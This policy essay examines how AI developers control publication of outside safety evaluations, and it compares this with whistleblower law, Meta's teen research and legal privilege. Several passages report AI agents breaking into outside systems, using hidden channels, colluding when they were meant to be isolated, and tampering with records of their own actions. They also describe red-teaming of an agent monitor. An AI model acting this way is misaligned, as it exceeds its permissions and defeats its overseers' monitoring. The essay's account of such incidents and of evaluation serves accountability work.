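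In October 2025, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions in a pilot report were justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed another set on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly. An evaluator that can read the original gives readers some protection against excessive redaction, provided it is free to disagree.

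### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR had much better access for its next assessment of Anthropic, but far more of the assessment was left out of the published version. Over several months, METR studied how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November it estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

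Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers speed up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported that it had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers cannot check this finding for themselves.

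METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, sets out the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted information. This right was much broader than the list Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, presumably because the work had begun under an older agreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

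METR's heavily redacted report still gave the public an estimate that outsiders could not have reached, because the acceleration in progress is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sound, but it also serves the company's commercial interests, and nobody outside can check it. Evidence about what speeds up AI research is valuable to competitors, and if faster progress is dangerous, spreading that evidence is dangerous too. Anthropic offered some support for METR's conclusion five days later. In an amended securities filing, it said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

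### An investigation limited by its scope

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done and why. Two staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, spent six days at the company and published their findings on 26 August. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

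Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their investigation of OpenAI's agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI agreed at the start that they could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but it could redact anything else non-public. The public report marks what OpenAI removed. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

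These redactions did little damage, because the investigators could still report that agents which should have been isolated from one another had communicated, cooperated in the attack and sometimes tampered with the records of their own actions. Paraphrases are weaker evidence than quotations, but readers can tell the two apart in the report.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using similar hidden channels in training since May and went on compromising its own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. A customer or regulator would want to know whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether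 OpenAI's planned fixes would be effective, but the investigators could not examine these questions under the agreed scope.

OpenAI deserves credit for widening access as the work went on. The original plan was a two-day visit, for which the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI brought them back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts on the last visit. If they had published after two days, readers would have had no redaction notice to alert them to how small the sample was, because OpenAI would not have removed anything.

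OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They stood by their conclusions but disclosed that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They also disclosed that they had been aware throughout that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. No contract required that restraint, and a contractual ban on retaliation would not entirely remove it.

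### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

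None of the four layers includes a duty to publish. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company decides whether anyone else may read the result. Financial audits work similarly, except that a listed American company has to publish its auditor's opinion.

The accord is voluntary and at first had no dates. The companies agreed on dates in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

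A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring a firm whose contract forbids it to publish anything. SB 53 might make some of the findings public, but only if the developer's framework includes the audit.

### Government evaluators

Government evaluators do not depend on AI companies for money, though they may depend on the companies for access. In the United States, the government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, comparing them by name with American models.

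DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the American centre did not need the company's cooperation to test them. An agency can more easily be frank about such a company than about one whose permission it needs to test the next model before release.

Political pressure can also make evaluators less frank. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This does not prove that anyone has changed a finding, but political caution reportedly stopped NIST from publishing its 2024 test of AI safeguards.

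The public also knows little about how the government tests AI models. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the administration's voluntary testing framework, and the two sides reached an agreement in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration nevertheless declined, in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, to produce key documents.

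The government could disclose which models it tests, when, and what happens after a failure without revealing the test questions, which need to stay secret. The results may be even harder to obtain than these procedures. Because companies take part voluntarily, the ruling that protected the nuclear industry's reports could protect the results too.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has published more about its own difficulties. While it was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, an agent behaved in ways the testers had not authorised, and the institute published an incident report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases and leaves this one for a later assessment, so the public had the institute's account before Anthropic's analysis. In December 2025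 the institute also published a report on trends across more than 30 models, which was not intended to rank individual companies.

### Leaks, dangerous details and independence

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models and then move to a competitor. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

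But control over publication does little to prevent leaks of this kind, because people who steal or sell secrets do not do it through published reports. Secure laptops, restrictions on working for two companies at once and enforceable confidentiality agreements address the danger more directly. A short list of redaction categories covers the remaining risk, that an evaluator publishes a secret by mistake.

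The risk of revealing dangerous details is a better argument for some control over publication. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the methods at once could have helped an attacker, and perhaps a misbehaving model. Delaying publication of the methods until a fixed date would deal with that risk, and the evaluator could still report immediately that the monitoring had failed.

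The company should also see a draft, because evaluators make mistakes, as the royal college's reviewers did at the Countess of Chester Hospital. A right to comment is enough to get errors corrected. OpenAI has described outside assessment as a protection against self-confirmation, and a company that approves the assessor's text loses much of that protection.

The hardest objection to answer against letting evaluators decide what to publish is that their access is voluntary. A company that expects to lose control of the findings may stop inviting evaluators. The royal colleges' reviews also depend on hospitals' cooperation. Only a legal duty to admit evaluators would remove the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, does not need an airline's permission to begin work or to publish.

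Outside access can be useful even before anyone publishes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and disclosed three in July 2026. While collecting transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. An evaluator barred from publishing might have prompted the same discovery, but Anthropic would have been freer not to disclose it.

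Some critics doubt that freedom to publish would make METR independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who could not audit people they had lived with or dated.

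METR's autumn reports are the best reply to this criticism, since an organisation anxious to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's risk report far from adequate. They do not answer the point about authority. Anthropic likens METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but they have legal authority and their agencies can order a bank to change. METR may publish much more but has no power to order anything. Having several evaluators with different points of view, as the open letter requests, would help with the social ties, because a friendly evaluator would know that a less friendly one was looking at the same company.

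No one is responsible for settling disputes over redactions. Under Anthropic's new terms, METR can say that it disagrees with a redaction, but the passage stays hidden, and readers have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence. A regulator with the right to read the unredacted report could settle the dispute. California's Office of Emergency Services already receives confidential summaries of internal risk, and it could receive the unredacted reports too if the legislature gave it the power and staff to judge them.

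## How withheld reports come out, and what the holder then faces

An outside evaluator whose contract lets a developer block publication has to stay silent, but the finding may reach the public in other ways. An employee may pass it on, a court or a public inquiry may order the company to produce it, or a journalist may find it.

| Route | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | Someone who has seen the report, and a recipient the law protects them for telling | The law protects few recipients and few subjects |
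| Court-ordered production | A lawsuit that survives the first attempts to dismiss it, and a report that still exists | The report is privileged, or the parties settle and keep it sealed |
| A public inquiry | A minister willing to set one up, usually after deaths | It comes years late, and witnesses abroad may refuse to take part |
| A journalist | A source, or a public agency that holds a copy | A private company can ignore the questions |

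Lawsuits brought out the asbestos companies' letters and the blood results behind DuPont's penalty, but those lawsuits needed someone who already had grounds to sue. Outsiders can sometimes find a problem without the holder's help. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but did not disclose it until independent researchers did. The researchers could find the damage because it was on someone else's website, whereas a bad test result on a company's own server leaves no such trace.

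### Which employees California protects

California's SB 53 protects some of the people most likely to see an AI company's test results. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A software engineer who finds an alarming result while repairing a server is probably not covered, and neither are outside evaluators, who work for someone else.

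A covered employee may report to:

- the state attorney general, including through a hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over them;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Journalists, unions, customers and evaluators such as METR are not on the list. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on it either, although it receives the companies' own incident reports.

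The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has nearly the same high threshold here as in the rest of the act. An employee who reports a chatbot's dangerous advice to people with diabetes would therefore have to rely on an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee, but generally only for reporting a suspected breach of the law.

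A frontier developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Confidentiality agreements remain enforceable for other purposes, such as keeping model designs from competitors. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) describes a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had illegally imposed restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements.

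SB 53 also makes it easier for employees to win retaliation cases. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order.

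Large developers must run a channel for anonymous internal reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. All frontier developers must tell covered staff about their rights.

These rules help information reach the government, but not the public. Covered employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only an annual summary that names nobody.

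### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email.

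The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

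OpenAI says that the three repeatedly broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. In a note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not explain it. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem.

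Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the researchers say they never received them in writing. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the dispute was at least partly about trade secrets rather than a safety evaluation.

The law would probably not protect the researchers' contact with outsiders. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, quoted by Nolan, pointed out that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press.

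Korbak wrote that he had been raising concerns for months about losing the ability to monitor what agents think, and that he believed OpenAI fired him for it, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. If either sued under SB 53, he would have to show that his internal warnings met the act's definition and contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove its explanation.

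The dismissals may already have discouraged others. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the embedded assessors OpenAI named in November.

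Warnings inside a company can also go unheeded without anyone losing a job. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the firings on 29 October. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that slowing down the testing would delay the models' release. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter.

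### Requests and subpoenas

A company does not have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) announced on 2 September that both companies had sent some information, but OpenAI had not released the logs the members wanted.

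A subpoena is a legal order, but enforcing it can take a long time. In its lawsuit over the attack, California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegation. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents as a party to the suit, and a judge can punish a company that destroys or withholds them. OpenAI could then face questions about both the attack and what it knew.

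### Meta's research on young users

An employee, journalists and the courts have exposed research by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. That September the *Journal* reported on the company's studies of Instagram and teenagers. One internal slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

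The figure came from a survey in which researchers asked Instagram users whether they had experienced any of 12 difficulties in the past month, such as loneliness or a poor body image. They then asked those who had whether Instagram made it better, worse or neither. Among teenage girls who had felt bad about their bodies, 32 per cent said Instagram made them feel worse.

The company replied that the slide misrepresented the data, because the one in three referred only to girls who already had the problem. It added that on 11 of the 12 difficulties, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It also noted that some of the other research involved only 40 teenagers. These were fair criticisms. The survey also had no comparison group, and a teenager may not know what causes her unhappiness. But the company published the two main slide decks, with its comments, only after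 the leak.

A later study was better designed to test cause and effect. In November 2025 a federal court in California unsealed a brief by school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the brief, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook. After a week they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. One employee compared staying silent to the tobacco industry's handling of what it knew about cigarettes. The districts also alleged that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

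Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, answered that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. People who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up, perhaps because they expected to. This is a real weakness, since participants in such a study always know whether they have stopped, but published research shares it. For a 2020 article in the *American Economic Review*, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. Meta could have published Mercury with the same caveat. Mercury also studied Facebook users in general, so it did not directly answer a question about girls on Instagram.

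The first two juries to rule on Meta's treatment of young people reached verdicts a day apart in March 2026. New Mexico had sued Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms and exposing children to sexual exploitation. The state's evidence included an internal 2021 survey in which 13 per cent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta has argued that surveys of users' perceptions do not measure how much content breaks its rules. On 24 March the New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million.

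In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram since childhood sued Meta and YouTube over her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Jurors heard about Project Myst, an internal survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found little connection between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta.

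Meta disagreed with both verdicts and said it would appeal, arguing that teenage mental health is too complex to blame on a single app. Juries do not explain which documents persuaded them, so nobody can say how much the research contributed. The New Mexico penalty was less than a day's revenue for Meta, which took in about $201 billion in 2025. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and the internal studies can be used in many of them.

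### Routing a report through lawyers

A company that fears such lawsuits can ask its lawyers to commission the research. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers to a company lawyer investigating suspected bribes. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents prepared because of a current or expected lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a plaintiff who cannot demand the lawyer's memo can still question the toxicologist under oath about the results of the animal tests.

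Courts also look at why a company commissioned a report. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One, an American bank, had its lawyers hire the security firm Mandiant to investigate. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and initially paid for the report from a budget for business-critical expenses. It gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

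English law reached a similar result in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979). The widow of a railwayman killed in a collision wanted the board's internal report on the accident. The House of Lords ordered the board to produce it, because preparing for litigation had not been the report's dominant purpose. Preventing another accident had been at least as important.

Privilege is also lost if the client uses a lawyer's advice to commit or hide a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied this exception to Meta. Its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers, and the judge thought this advice might have been meant to reduce the company's liability. Meta called the exchanges routine legal advice and denied that anyone had deleted research. A month earlier, current and former employees had told Congress that after Haugen's leak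 Meta's lawyers encouraged staff to involve them in sensitive studies so that privilege would cover communications about the studies. Meta replied that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

Some American companies claim a further privilege for "self-critical analysis", which would protect honest internal reviews even if no lawyer took part. A federal court in Washington, D.C. recognised it in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), for staff meetings that reviewed patients' deaths. Other courts have mostly refused to extend it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a company to give an injured seaman the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The court reasoned that companies have many incentives to hold routine safety reviews and would rarely stop because a court might see the minutes. Companies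 that want stronger protection usually have to find it in a statute, such as the one covering reports to patient-safety organisations.

### A duty of candour at British inquiries

Public inquiries can demand documents but depend heavily on people who know which documents matter. In 1989 a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool football fans. A panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their mistakes and blamed the supporters. Lawless (2026) reports in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons unanimously passed a bill on 14 July 2026 to prevent such cover-ups.

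The bill requires public authorities and officials to tell an inquiry or inquest if they have relevant information, without waiting to be asked. Once directed to help, they must hand over what is likely to be relevant, point out what is especially significant and correct errors. Intentionally obstructing an inquiry by failing to do this would be a crime carrying up to two years in prison, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). A separate offence would cover officials who mislead the public in a seriously improper way.

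The same duty would apply to private companies that had health and safety responsibilities connected with the incident, and to those that provided a service under a direct contract with a public authority and significantly affected the public. It might cover a royal college reviewing a hospital ward under contract, but might not cover a supplier further down the chain, as Arconic was at Grenfell Tower.

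The duty begins only with an inquiry or investigation, so it would not make a hospital publish a bad review while its patients were still at risk. It also exempts privileged information, so there would still be a reason to route reports through lawyers. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the government plans to extend the duty to other investigations, including those into serious healthcare incidents and serious breaches of health and safety. The duty would then apply earlier, since such investigations are far more common than public inquiries.

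The bill passed its second reading in the House of Lords on 1 September, according to Major, in *Hillsborough Law update*. It had not yet become law when UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) was updated on 26 November. It is expected to become law before the current session of Parliament ends, according to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*.

### Whether disclosure punishes those who test

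A company has less reason to commission a safety test when a bad report is more likely to come out. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 70 per cent chance of a good result, which would bring in $5 million of extra sales. A bad result, if published, would cost $10 million. The company expects to gain $1.5 million by testing if it can hide a bad result, but to lose $1.5 million if it must publish either result, so in the second case it does not test.

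The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell formalized this argument in a 2012 article on product risks. They found that compulsory disclosure is better for consumers once a company has the information, but voluntary disclosure encourages companies to gather more of it, and either effect can be larger. The difference disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were at fault.

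Meta's documents offer some support for this. The day after the *Journal* published its Instagram story, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to colleagues that Apple seemed to do little research of this kind and received less criticism, according to an email disclosed in the New Mexico case. But Meta had no legal duty to publish the studies. The threat came from leaks and lawsuits, and these would remain if every disclosure law were repealed.

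American states passed laws to reduce companies' fear of environmental audits, in which a company checks its own compliance with pollution law. Oregon passed the first in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. Some made the audits privileged, while others waived penalties for violations that a company found, reported and corrected. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that companies in those states had begun to audit more, which suggests that fear of disclosure was not a large deterrent. Companies may have had enough reasons to audit already, such as finding violations before an inspector did.

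EPA opposed the privilege laws but has reduced penalties since 1995 for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in a 2008 study that companies were more likely to report themselves under this policy if EPA had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. This suggests that lenience works best when companies expect to be caught. Audits are an imperfect comparison because they check compliance with known rules, while a study of a new chemical or AI model may reveal a danger that no rule covers.

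The stronger reply is that the law can require the test as well as the disclosure. Suppose the company in the example above cannot sell the product without testing it, and would earn $20 million from sales before any gain or loss from the result. It then expects to make $18.5 million by testing and publishing, and nothing by refusing to test. The rules for medicines and pesticides already work this way. Since 2007 the EU has applied a similar rule, "no data, no market", to most chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year.

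Under American law, companies must send EPA the safety data they have about a new industrial chemical but generally don't have to create any. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported EPA's estimate that only about 15 per cent of notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. Congress strengthened EPA's power to order tests in 2016.

Compulsory testing can cover only the dangers a regulator has thought of. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting each AI developer choose its own tests, but a developer can then leave out the one it expects to fail. A law can combine the two approaches by requiring minimum tests for every product and reducing penalties for a company that does more testing and promptly reports what it finds. The lower penalty should apply to the harm the company has disclosed, and end if the company keeps selling the product without fixing it.
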